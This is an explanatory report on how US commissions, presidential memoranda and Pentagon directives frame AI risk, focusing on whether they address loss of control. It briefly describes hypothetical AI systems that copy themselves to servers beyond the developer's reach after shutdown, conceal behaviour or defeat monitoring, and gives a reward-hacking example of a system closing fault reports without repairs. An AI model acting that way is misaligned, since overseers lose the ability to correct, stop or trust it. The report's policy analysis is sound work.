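# How national security commissions and strategy documents frame AI risk

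## What are these documents, and what would it mean for one to take loss of control seriously?

Governments publish their views on artificial intelligence (AI) and national security in expert commission reports, presidential orders, defence strategies and annual threat assessments. The best-known US documents are the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up; NSM-25, a memorandum that President Joe Biden signed in October 2024; and NSPM-11, which President Donald Trump issued in June 2026 to replace NSM-25. The United Kingdom, NATO and other American allies publish their own strategies.

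Much of this writing follows a competition frame, in which AI is an instrument of national power and the main danger is a rival getting ahead. AI safety researchers raise a different worry, that people could lose control of an AI system and be unable to regain it. To judge how seriously a government takes that worry, readers need to know how much force a given document has and what words such as "control" mean in it.

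### Orders and advice

A congressional commission is a temporary advisory body that studies a problem and sends Congress a report. *Congressional Commissions* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) counts more than 170 of them since 1989. Members of Congress appoint at least some of the commissioners. Commissions "lack the power to implement their recommendations", and critics complain that decision-makers mostly ignore them. A commission's report is therefore good evidence of what well-connected experts thought at the time, but much weaker evidence of what the government went on to do.

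A presidential memorandum is an order to the executive branch. In *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000), Randolph Moss, acting head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, advised the White House that a directive has the same legal effect as an executive order, whatever its title, and stays in force under the next president until that president acts. NSM-25 therefore did not lapse when Biden left office. A document's legal force depends on whether the president meant to give an order. In *Status of Presidential Memorandum Addressing the Use of Polygraphs* (2009), Justice Department lawyers concluded that four undated pages by President Lyndon Johnson on lie-detector tests bound nobody, because the White House had never issued them as a directive and no one at the time took them to have legal effect.

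The changing initials have no legal meaning. Presidents rename the series of national security directives, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Presidential Directives* (2019). Biden's were National Security Memoranda, and Trump's are National Security Presidential Memoranda. If a directive relies on a power that Congress granted, Congress can amend the underlying law or refuse to fund the directive. It may be unable to repeal a directive that relies on the president's own constitutional powers.

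The Executive Office of the President's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), or NSM-25, is a binding order, but its last section makes all of it "subject to the availability of appropriations", so an agency without funds has an excuse not to carry it out. The same section rules out any right that a private person could enforce in court.

Strategies sit somewhere between advice and orders. US law requires the president to send Congress a classified National Security Strategy, with an unclassified summary if he wishes. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2015 National Security Strategy* (2017) notes that presidents had published the strategy openly since 1987, and that it tended to list broad priorities without ranking them or explaining how the government would achieve each one. The defence act for 2017 also created a separate National Defense Strategy, according to the Congressional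 Research Service. A strategy can shape what officials ask for and what they defend in budget meetings, but few passages are likely to give a named agency a specific task and a deadline.

The annual threat assessment comes from the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the US intelligence agencies. The statute (*50 U.S.C. § 3043b*, in the legal database Counsel Stack) requires an unclassified report to Congress each year on worldwide threats to US national security and allows a classified annex. The assessment describes threats but doesn't assign anyone tasks.

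Departmental directives are binding, but only within one department. The Pentagon calls its directives, instructions and manuals "issuances". They set policy, assign responsibilities and explain how staff are to carry out laws and presidential orders, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Issuances Website*. The current rules for writing them are in *DOW Issuances Program* (2026), published under the administration's present name for the department, the Department of War. A president's order on AI will usually have to pass through a document of this kind before it changes a programme manager's daily work.

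Many national security directives stay classified for years or decades. NSM-25 has a classified annex, which the White House described only as covering further sensitive issues, "including countering adversary use of AI". So if a public document doesn't mention a danger, officials may still have written about it elsewhere.

### Four dangers

In the competition frame, the main danger is that a rival has a lead. This can happen without any system malfunctioning or anyone breaking a law. If another country's intelligence service acquired a model that sorted intercepted messages in an hour while its American counterpart needed a day, the harm, on this view, would be the American service's disadvantage.

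Misuse is harm that somebody causes on purpose with an AI system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research survey with an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes criminals using AI to produce material for fraud and blackmail. An accident is a failure in a system that its operators still control. The report also lists a case in which an AI agent (a system that takes actions with little human oversight) exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool. This was an accident because the user did not want the agent to do it, and somebody could still switch the agent off.

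Loss of control begins when that last condition fails. In Bengio and colleagues' definition, at least one general-purpose AI system is running "outside of anyone's control", and getting that control back would be "extremely costly or impossible". An example would be an agent that copies itself to rented servers its developer cannot reach and keeps working after the developer shuts down the original. The word "anyone's" excludes cases such as a foreign spy service stealing a model and running it. The developer has lost the model but the thieves control it, so the case belongs under misuse or a rival's lead.

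The definition of loss of control has changed. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) spoke of "no clear path to regaining control", a phrase that survives in the 2026 edition's glossary. If engineers knew how to stop a runaway system, but only by switching off the data centres that a country's banks and hospitals depend on, they would have a clear path to regaining control, but taking it would be ruinous. The newer definition covers that case and the older one arguably does not. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency plan on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible". It argues that where regaining control is impossible, extinction need not follow, but people would be stuck indefinitely with whatever outcome they got.

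Other definitions set the bar lower. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", with no condition about how hard recovery would be. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found so much variety in existing definitions that its researchers proposed three grades in *All Governances Papers*, namely deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. The 2026 report's definition is stricter, so a fair reader should also give a government credit for dealing with the steps that lead up to loss of control in that sense, such as an agent evading monitoring before its operators catch it.

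Bengio and colleagues also distinguish active from passive loss of control. Their definition and most of their analysis concern the active kind, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. In the passive kind, people lose control gradually because they rely so widely on AI for decisions or other important functions of society, even though no system resists them. A staff officer who approves every machine recommendation unread is a small example of this reliance, though one officer doing so would not amount to a loss of control scenario.

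They name three conditions that must all hold for active loss of control. The system must be capable of undermining control, for instance by concealing its behaviour or planning over long periods. It must have a propensity to use those abilities that way. And people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity, which depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. The propensity can come from misalignment, meaning that the system tends to act against its developers' or users' intentions. It can also come from a person who builds or instructs the system to escape oversight, in which case loss of control overlaps with misuse.

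Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some find it implausible, while others think outcomes as bad as human extinction are possible. A government could reasonably conclude that the risk is small and still take it seriously. Taking it seriously means considering it as a separate problem and deciding what, if anything, to do about it, and a document can show whether officials have done so.

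### Four tests for a document

1. Who or what is the grammatical subject of the threat? In "adversaries may exploit AI", the adversary acts and AI is the tool. In "an AI agent may disable its monitoring", the system acts. An author who never makes an AI system the subject of a harmful verb has probably not described active loss of control. (The passive kind has people as its subject, who hand over too much.)
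2. What does the definitions section include? In an order, a definition tells an agency how far its job extends. A broad term such as "AI safety" may take in loss of control without naming it, so the wording of each entry counts as well as the list of terms.
3. Which dangers get a tasking, a deadline or money? A tasking is an order that gives a named agency a named job. NSM-25 contains a plain specimen on the subject of skilled workers: within 180 days the Chair of the Council of Economic Advisers was to prepare an analysis of the AI talent market.
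4. Which dangers does the author only mention? These turn up in a preamble or at the end of a list, and no agency has to do anything about them.

The verbs in a tasking matter as much as the deadlines. Under NSM-25, the Department of Energy "shall launch" a pilot project on AI training within 180 days, and an auditor could check whether it did. When the department plans new computing facilities, it "shall consider" whether large-scale AI is relevant to its mission, a requirement an official can meet by thinking about the question briefly.

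The tests should also vary with the type of document. A commission cannot assign tasks, so its recommendations take the place of orders. Threat assessments are not meant to contain orders, so a lack of deadlines does not count against them. The third test matters most for presidential memoranda and departmental directives, because their purpose is to assign tasks.

Judging by the three conditions, a tasking on loss of control might require an agency to test models for the ability to evade oversight, fund research on misalignment, or limit what AI agents may do on sensitive networks. A requirement to plan for failure would also count. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report on warning signs, grades situations by severity. At level 5, the control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised and corrective measures do not work. Officials who adopted such a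 scale would have to decide in advance who acts at each level.

### Why counting words misleads

Searching a document for "control" is not enough to show whether it takes loss of control seriously, because the word has too many meanings. It can refer to command over troops, a government's power over a company that supplies it, or people's hold over a machine. NSM-25 uses "chain of command and control" for military authority and "classified or controlled information" for secrecy. Comparing documents over time has also become harder, because Trump has told the executive branch to write "super intelligence" or "SI" where it used to write "AI", as MeriTalk (2026), a trade publication on government technology, reported in October. A search for "AI" would miss the newer papers, and a search for "superintelligence", which researchers use to mean AI far beyond human ability, would bring up papers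 about ordinary software.

Take an invented sentence from an imaginary defence directive:

"Because adversaries are racing to field advanced AI, the Department shall within 180 days secure control of its AI suppliers, preserve commanders' control of their forces, and guard against misuse, accidents and loss of control."

The threat in the sentence is a rival's lead, although a word count would suggest that the author is worried about machines. "Control" appears three times, and "loss of control" is included in an order with a deadline. But the only party doing anything threatening is "adversaries", who are racing to field AI, and no cause is given for the "loss of control".

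If the directive defined only "adversary" and "AI supplier," the phrase "loss of control" could mean a system that nobody can stop, a chip factory that has passed into foreign ownership, or a battalion that has lost radio contact. Officials could comply under any of these readings, and they would have good reason to choose the one that is easiest to meet.

The 180-day deadline applies to all three verbs, but only the first leads to anything an inspector could check for at the deadline, such as a signed contract. "Preserve" requires commanders only to continue what they are doing, and "guard against" requires no particular product. None of it is funded. The document assigns a concrete task for the supplier problem but only mentions misuse, accidents and loss of control.

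To pass the tests, the order would have to define loss of control and describe an AI system that does something its operators cannot stop. It would also have to name an office and give it a deadline and a budget for finding out whether the department's own AI agents halt when an operator tells them to.

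## What did the US National Security Commission on AI say in 2021?

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018, in the defence act for fiscal year 2019. Its fifteen commissioners worked for two years and, after a unanimous vote, sent their final report to Congress and President Biden on 1 March 2021, according to the press release in Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). Most of the report is a plan for keeping the United States ahead of China in AI. The commissioners discuss AI systems that behave in unintended ways mainly in two chapters and an appendix. In the chapter on autonomous weapons, they use the words "loss of control" in a sentence about preventing the spread of such weapons.

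### The mandate and the members

The act asked for recommendations on advancing AI to "comprehensively address the national security and defense needs of the United States". NSCAI's *Preface* lists the topics Congress gave the commission. Many are about competition, such as national competitiveness, the means of keeping a technological advantage, and investment in research. Others are ethical concerns, the future evolution of AI, and the risks of military use. The Cipher Brief's *A New Warfighting Paradigm* quotes the clause on risk, which covers American and foreign military uses, "including international law of armed conflict, international humanitarian law, and escalation dynamics".

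So Congress asked specifically about the laws of war and about how conflicts grow. The mandate allowed the commissioners to consider loss of control as part of the future evolution of AI, but did not require it. The statutory definition of AI also left room for the topic. Its first entry covers any artificial system that performs tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight", according to a footnote in NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*.

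Members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the commissioners, according to The Washington Times (2021). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive and chairman of Google who later co-wrote a strategy for superintelligence, chaired the commission. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. Four others held senior posts at companies that sell cloud computing to the government: Safra Catz at Oracle, Andrew Jassy at Amazon, Eric Horvitz at Microsoft and Andrew Moore at Google. Chris Darby ran In-Q-Tel, an investment fund that serves the US intelligence agencies, and Gilman Louie was a partner in a venture capital firm.

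The researchers were Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, William Mark of the research institute SRI International, and Kenneth Ford of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition. José-Marie Griffiths was president of Dakota State University. Jason Matheny had run the intelligence agencies' research arm and then founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Mignon Clyburn had served on the Federal Communications Commission, and Katharina McFarland had been an assistant secretary of defence for acquisition.

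Yll Bajraktari, the staff director, described the mission from Congress as maintaining "the United States' advantage" in AI (Bajraktari, in *Letter from the Executive Director*). He added that the staff had heard concern that AI, "like any technology", could create new challenges and worsen existing problems. The comparison is reasonable for misuse and accidents, which any technology can bring, but it fits loss of control badly because few other technologies could hide their actions from their operators.

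### The case for winning

NSCAI's *The Final Report* has sixteen chapters in two halves, "Defending America in the AI Era" (chapters 1 to 8) and "Winning the Technology Competition" (chapters 9 to 16). Nearly every chapter has a "Blueprint for Action" with steps for particular agencies, and the commissioners also supplied draft bills and executive orders. Chapter 4, on autonomous weapons, has no blueprint because the commissioners put their detailed proposals in the chapter itself.

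The executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report* opens with the convictions that AI will be a source of enormous power for the companies and countries that harness it, and that America's technological predominance is under threat for the first time since the Second World War. The commissioners wrote that China has the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States as the world's leader in AI within a decade "if current trends do not change".

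NSCAI's *Draft Final Report*, released in January 2021, gives thin support for that forecast. A footnote cites a December 2019 ranking of countries by the media company Tortoise. For the related claim that China was already a peer in some areas of AI, the footnote cites an essay that Schmidt himself wrote with the political scientist Graham Allison.

The draft explains more fully why a lead would matter so much. A company with more users collects more data, which improves its algorithms and so attracts more users, until a few companies dominate. If those companies were Chinese, the commissioners argued, the Chinese government could harvest foreigners' data and gain the power to coerce and propagandise abroad. They also argued that people cannot react quickly enough to stop drone swarms, missiles or cyber attacks directed by AI, so a country that tries to defend itself without AI is inviting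 disaster.

From this the commissioners drew a long list of demands. The main ones with a figure, a date or a new office attached were these:

| Subject | What the commissioners asked for |
|---|---|
| Armed forces | Military "AI readiness" by 2025 |
| Civilian research | Double non-defence spending on AI research every year, to $32 billion a year by 2026 |
| Research centres | Triple the number of National AI Research Institutes |
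| Computer chips | Stay at least two generations ahead of China |
| White House | A Technology Competitiveness Council led by the vice president |
| Staff | A Digital Service Academy to train officials, and a civilian reserve of digital experts |
| Disinformation | A task force and an operations centre open around the clock |

According to the summary of Chapter 3 in NSCAI's *AI and Warfare*, being AI-ready meant, among other things, that troops would have basic digital skills and the software and infrastructure they needed. Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021) reported that the commissioners wanted the intelligence agencies to be AI-ready by the same date.

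The commission's target of doubling non-defence research spending each year to reach $32 billion in 2026 implies a starting level of about $1 billion in 2021. With defence research included, spending would rise to as much as $40 billion a year within five years, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NSCAI Final Report Prioritizes U.S. Global Competition*. The commissioners called $40 billion a "modest down payment", as VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Issues Report* noted, and expected the government eventually to spend hundreds of billions.

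### Autonomous weapons

The commissioners wrote most directly about machines acting on their own in Chapter 4, NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. They reached four judgments:

1. Armed forces can use properly designed and tested autonomous weapons lawfully, provided a human commander or operator authorises their use.
2. The Pentagon's existing procedures, including its rules on autonomy in weapons, are capable of ensuring that American systems are safe and reliable.
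3. There is "little evidence" that US competitors have equally rigorous procedures.
4. The United States should not support a global ban.

In the commission's view, once a person has authorised an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon can carry out the later steps alone and the person remains accountable. How often a weapon needs authorisation depends on the setting. One that spends a long time in a city may need it more often than a similar one underwater, where conditions change less. The commissioners thought requiring approval at every step would be "neither realistic nor desirable", since it might push commanders towards unguided weapons that do more collateral damage.

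The commission gave three reasons against banning lethal autonomous weapons. First, governments had discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Second, nobody could verify compliance, because inspectors would need short-notice access to the code inside other countries' weapons, and states would refuse. Third, Russian or Chinese promises "likely would be empty ones", so a treaty would mostly restrain countries that obey international law. A treaty might also divide the United States from allies who signed it.

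The commission's objection that a ban on autonomous weapons could not be verified is hard to reconcile with another part of the chapter. The commissioners also wanted the United States to declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China for the same pledge. They admitted that nobody could verify this either, but thought it could still help, since each side would have less incentive to automate its own launch decisions if it believed the others had not. They probably treated the two proposals differently because the nuclear pledge restated existing US policy, while a ban would have taken away weapons they wanted.

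The commission rejected a ban on autonomous weapons but warned that their "unchecked global use" could lead to unintended escalation, in which a conflict grows without any government choosing to enlarge it. Systems might fail to perform as intended or interact with an opponent's systems in complex, untested ways, and machines or people might misread signals. AI would also speed up fighting in general, leaving less time to calm a crisis.

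By the definitions in the previous section, the first of these causes is an accident, and the others can begin as accidents. In an escalation, people may lose control of the war even while each weapon still obeys its operators, because the exchange of fire moves too fast for anyone to stop. This is a serious loss of control, and close to a worry among AI safety researchers that machines could act faster than people can correct them. But the commissioners were describing the results of poor testing, haste or bad luck, not a system that conceals its behaviour or evades its operators.

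The commissioners were confident in American testing procedures but wrote that the United States "cannot assume" that other countries will test their weapons properly. They also wrote that as success in battle comes to depend on AI, pressure on all states may lead them to rush untested systems into service and prefer designs that react quickly, which leaves less time for human oversight. They made this point while assessing competitors' procedures, and did not ask whether their own 2025 deadline might add to the pressure.

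The commissioners made five recommendations. Besides the nuclear pledge, they wanted talks with Russia and China about how AI affects crises, common standards with allies, research on ways to verify future arms control agreements, and research on stopping the spread of autonomous weapons. Two ideas in these recommendations come closest to a safeguard against runaway machines. The United States, Russia and China could negotiate rules for autonomous military systems, modelled on a 1972 agreement about incidents at sea. They could also build "automated escalation tripwires" into their systems, which would prevent a machine from escalating in certain situations unless a human intervened. The commissioners presented both as steps governments could take after talks had begun, but they named no agency to design the tripwires and gave no deadline.

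The phrase "loss of control" appears on page 101 of the commission's report, in the recommendation on the spread of weapons. The commissioners wanted the Pentagon and the Department of Energy to fund research on features that stop unauthorised people from using or reprogramming a weapon, but they set no budget or date. They said the United States might share such features with Russia and China to prevent "the proliferation or loss of control" of certain autonomous weapons. The danger in that sentence is misuse by a terrorist or thief who has somebody else's weapon.

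In an endnote to the same sentence, the commissioners wrote that the United States had shared the technology of permissive action links with the Soviet Union in the 1970s. These locks prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without permission. The commissioners doubted that an equivalent existed for AI. It would have to reduce the risk of "unauthorized or accidental escalation by an AI system", wording in which the AI system itself commits the unauthorised act, without also making the system a much better weapon. This is a real difficulty, because a technique for making a system do only what its owners want may also improve its military performance, so a government would hesitate to give it to a rival. The commissioners added only that any cooperation would have to proceed case by case.

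### Justified confidence

Chapter 7 is about whether AI systems work. The term "justified confidence" comes from an international engineering standard, which defines assurance as the grounds for such confidence. According to the summary in NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, the commissioners' first reason for wanting it was practical, since leaders will not adopt unreliable systems and Congress will not pay for them. Steve Chien made the same connection when he called justified confidence "the critical issue" for widespread deployment, as MeriTalk's *Feds Offer Recommendations on Scaling AI* reported.

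The chapter covers five areas: robust and reliable AI, human-machine cooperation, testing, leadership, and accountability. On reliability, the commissioners wrote that current systems are often brittle near the limits of their abilities, and that those limits are hard to identify in advance. They wanted agencies to design systems to limit the consequences of a failure in any one part. Software would monitor each component and handle errors when something unusual happened. Agencies would also commission aggressive stress tests and fund research into explaining how AI systems reach their results.

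These measures would help against loss of control, although the commissioners proposed them for other reasons. An operator who can watch a system as it runs is better placed to notice it misbehaving, whatever the cause. But the commissioners were thinking of foreign spies when they wrote in a footnote that monitoring must itself be protected, or it could create new openings for "external espionage or tampering". They did not mention that the monitored system might try to defeat the monitoring. Bengio and colleagues include the ability to do so among the conditions for active loss of control.

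The summary comes closest to describing a catastrophe in a line about accountability, which says Congress and the public need to see that the government can catch critical flaws "in time to prevent inadvertent disasters". It treats these disasters as accidents arising from flaws that engineers can find and fix.

The commission recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, publish and regularly update standards and tools for judging AI systems. It wanted every department critical to national security, and each branch of the armed services, to appoint a full-time senior official for responsible AI. At the time, only the Pentagon had a dedicated lead, and staff elsewhere did the work part-time as volunteers. The commission also recommended that agencies set up reviews of the riskiest systems and let employees raise concerns about irresponsible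 development.

Chapters 4 and 7 are hard to reconcile on testing. In Chapter 4, the commissioners judged that existing Pentagon procedures were capable of ensuring safe and reliable autonomous weapons. In Chapter 7, they wrote that traditional testing cannot provide that assurance for AI, that agencies lack common measures of trustworthiness, and that the government needs "an entirely new type" of testing. The two positions could be compatible if "existing procedures" means the Pentagon's system of legal reviews and senior approvals, into which better tests would later fit. Chapter 4 supports this reading by referring readers to Chapter 7 for changes to testing. But a senior official's approval still wouldn't make a weapon safe if the tests behind it were inadequate.

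### Goals, values and more general AI

NSCAI's final report includes, as an appendix, an abridged version of its July 2020 guidelines, *Key Considerations for Responsible Development & Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*. The introduction to the guidelines offers a paradigm for aligning AI systems' behaviour "to goals and values". Part of this is legal and political, covering privacy, fairness and the law of armed conflict, and part is technical. The guidelines recommend that engineers record how a system trades one objective against another, and set limits on outcomes it must never produce.

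A passage on page 7 raises problems that AI safety researchers would recognise. The commissioners listed "reward hacking" among the unintentional failures of AI. This happens when a developer trains a system by rewarding it according to some measure, and the system finds a way to score well that defeats the purpose. If an air force rewarded a maintenance system for reducing the number of open fault reports, for example, the system could close the reports without repairing the aircraft. The commissioners also warned that if engineers specify a system's values inadequately, the result may be "unexpected and costly behaviors", as in the fable of the Sorcerer's Apprentice.

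The commission used the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice to illustrate badly chosen goals. The apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop, and the house floods, so the story is equally about loss of control. The engineering practices that follow in the report include documentation, audits, protections while a system runs, and tests under "a thorough list of realistic conditions". None of them deals with a system that keeps going when its operator wants it to stop.

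In a recommendation that follows from the passage, the commissioners asked the heads of seven departments, agencies or groups of agencies, including the Pentagon and the FBI, to implement the guidelines. They wanted the same standards to apply to systems the government buys. They also stressed that agencies should remain free to write their own policies. An agency could therefore adopt the guidelines and decide for itself how much attention to give reward hacking.

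The introductory part, "Artificial Intelligence in Context", has a short passage on more general AI. In the January draft, the commissioners explained that some researchers use the term artificial general intelligence for the goal of taking AI beyond narrow skills, and said that achieving it would have an enormous impact on the economy, society and security. They described breakthroughs as "decades away and in no way guaranteed", but said the United States "should not shy away" from working towards systems with more human-like capabilities. The closest thing to a recommendation is therefore to build such systems, and the passage contains no warning about what they might do.

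The commissioners gave no argument for their estimate of decades. Two pages earlier, they had called forecasting AI difficult and noted that few people five years before would have predicted the recent progress in language. Given that difficulty, they could have concluded more cautiously that more general systems might arrive sooner than expected, and that somebody in government should think about how to control them.

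The final version differs little from the draft in the parts that can be compared. The sixteen chapters kept their order and subjects. The section on more general AI kept its heading and its first sentence, which contrasts AI's narrow skills with human abilities, and the remark about the difficulty of forecasting also remained. In the draft's introduction, the commissioners wrote that autonomous weapons raise the risk of military escalation "if improperly designed or used". In the final executive summary, they broadened this condition to unchecked use around the world and added the risk of instability in a crisis.

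### Reception

The report's race language drew immediate criticism. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* complained that the national media had paid little attention to the report while senior officials were reading it with admiration. According to the article, officials liked the report because it confirmed the belief, already held by Democrats and Republicans in government, that the United States was in a long struggle with China for supremacy and might lose.

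Others found the most useful material in the commissioners' own warnings. In *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for weapons treaties, reported the rejection of a ban and picked out battlefield decisions as the one area where the commissioners worried about rapid weaponisation of AI. Just Security's *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons*, a critique of Chapter 4, starts from the same list of escalation risks. At a panel the same week, Paul Scharre, whose book on autonomous weapons the commissioners cite, asked the policy researcher Helen Toner about the strategic risks in the report. According to the transcript, *AI and the Role of Confidence Building Measures*, she began with proliferation and gave autonomous drones as an example of AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction. These critics' discussion with the commissioners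 was about weapons and war between states.

The commissioners had already answered the charge of militarism in their interim report of November 2019, where they wrote that they were "not glorifying the prospect of AI-enabled warfare" (Breaking Defense, 2019). They argued that new technology is almost always used in the pursuit of power, and that because competitors were making military use of AI, the United States also had to examine it "through a military lens". The final report added the proposals for talks with Russia and China. Schmidt told a House hearing on 12 March 2021 that the United States must offer a "democratic model" of AI for national security that respects privacy and civil liberties.

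These answers defend the commissioners' motives. A critic of the race could accept them and still object that when each government speeds up because the other might, both end up fielding untested systems. The commissioners would have to reply that holding back does nothing to slow China. They asserted this about a weapons ban, but in proposing talks they assumed that Beijing does respond to what Washington does.

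### What became law or policy

The commissioners sent Congress recommendations as they worked, and by the time their final report appeared, Congress had already adopted several in the defence act for fiscal year 2021. The commissioners noted that the executive branch had taken up others. Proposals on recruiting and training AI experts were especially successful, according to *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) Releases Final Report and Recommendations*, a summary by HFES, a professional society for human factors researchers.

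Two later decisions match recommendations in the final report, although others had also pressed for them. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gave the American semiconductor industry roughly $52 billion. In its Nuclear Posture Review of the same year, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions on using nuclear weapons, a public statement recommended in Chapter 4. In November 2024, Biden and President Xi Jinping of China jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

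## Is human control of weapons the same thing as preventing loss of control?

The 2021 commission opposed a ban on autonomous weapons and trusted the Pentagon's own rules to keep American ones safe. The main rules are in Directive 3000.09, which binds the whole Defense Department. They concern control over the use of force, meaning that a person has exercised judgement before a weapon attacks. Control over an AI system, by contrast, means that the system stays within the limits its operators set and stops when they tell it to. A department can have either kind of control without the other, and the directive does not cover AI agents that are not used with weapons.

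### How the directive works

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, called the January 2023 revision the first major update since he led the group that drafted the original. The central rule in both versions is that designers must build each weapon so that the people in charge of it can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

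The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, even if it steers itself towards them.

Neither version of the policy requires a person to approve each shot, though many people believe otherwise. Before the 2023 revision, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. Operators can exercise judgement earlier, when they decide whether and where to switch a weapon on. For example, a ship's crew may have only seconds to respond to a missile attack, so their real decision is whether to activate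 the defensive gun.

That is a practical reason to keep the standard flexible, but the flexibility leaves outsiders unable to tell what would fall short of it. The Arms Control Association noted that officials again failed to clarify "appropriate levels" in 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity.

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon will stay within the time and area the commander intended or, if it cannot, will stop or ask an operator before continuing.

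Some weapons skip this review, including supervised ones that defend a base or a crewed ship against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. The 2012 directive did not let the waiver cover a weapon's legal review. The 2023 paragraph on waivers has no such exception, although another part of the directive still requires legal reviews. Outsiders cannot easily judge how strictly officials apply these rules. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons in connection with the process.

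The directive also requires the armed services to limit failures that could lead to an "unintended engagement", which means using force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to attack. The glossary lists causes such as human error, faulty software, jamming and enemy cyber attacks. The list is open-ended, so it could include a weapon that misbehaved because its training had given it the wrong goal. In 2023 officials added that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, not achieving the lowest possible risk by never firing.

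### The words "loss of control"

The phrase "loss of control" appears eleven times in the original 2012 version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Three of these add "to unauthorized parties", which plainly means someone else taking over the weapon, such as an enemy hacker redirecting a drone. The other eight mention only loss of control of the system and, read alone, could describe a weapon that no one controls any longer.

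The 2023 revision is good evidence of what "loss of control" meant to the department, because officials removed the phrase from all eight passages. In three, they referred instead to interference by "unauthorized parties". In the other five, they kept only the general duty to limit failures. They therefore seem to have understood the phrase as a matter of intruders and malfunctions, which means that in the 2012 text it was mostly about security.

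One 2012 rule came closer to the ordinary meaning of loss of control. If an uncrewed aircraft or vehicle with semi-autonomous weapons lost contact with its operator, the system was not to choose new targets by itself. The 2023 text omits this wording but has other protections. Before a system is fielded, reviewers must verify that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, and that somebody is monitoring for changes in the environment, the data or the way troops use it.

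The 2023 revision also applied the department's 2020 AI ethics principles to weapons. Under the "governable" principle, the department must be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This is the closest the directive comes to loss of control in the AI safety sense, because it concerns a system that itself does something its operators did not want.

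### The update due in September 2026

Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. No new version appears to have become public by early October. The Pentagon may have finished one without announcing it. It revised a related document, its targeting doctrine, in April without public disclosure, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report.

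So it is unknown what the update changes or will change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires it to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command", and requires the department to review the directive every year. The new text must also fit the memorandum's general policy that AI be "steerable, and controllable". Officials could meet these terms by writing detailed requirements about shutting systems down, or by restating that commanders are in charge.

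Two former officials, Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, assessed the order in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Horowitz, who had been responsible for the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, thought another update made sense because the technology was changing so fast, but said everything depended on its substance. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued for updating the existing definitions while keeping their basic structure.

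Officials are under pressure to allow more autonomy. According to the Bloomberg report, the revised doctrine describes AI that "initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", a stronger promise than any in the 2023 directive. On 30 September, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and provide autonomous systems across the armed forces, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

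US Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The provision concerns who authorises killing, so it would not necessarily help with an AI system that ignores its operators without firing a weapon.

### Promises between governments

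The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a revised text that November. It is not legally binding. More than fifty governments had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

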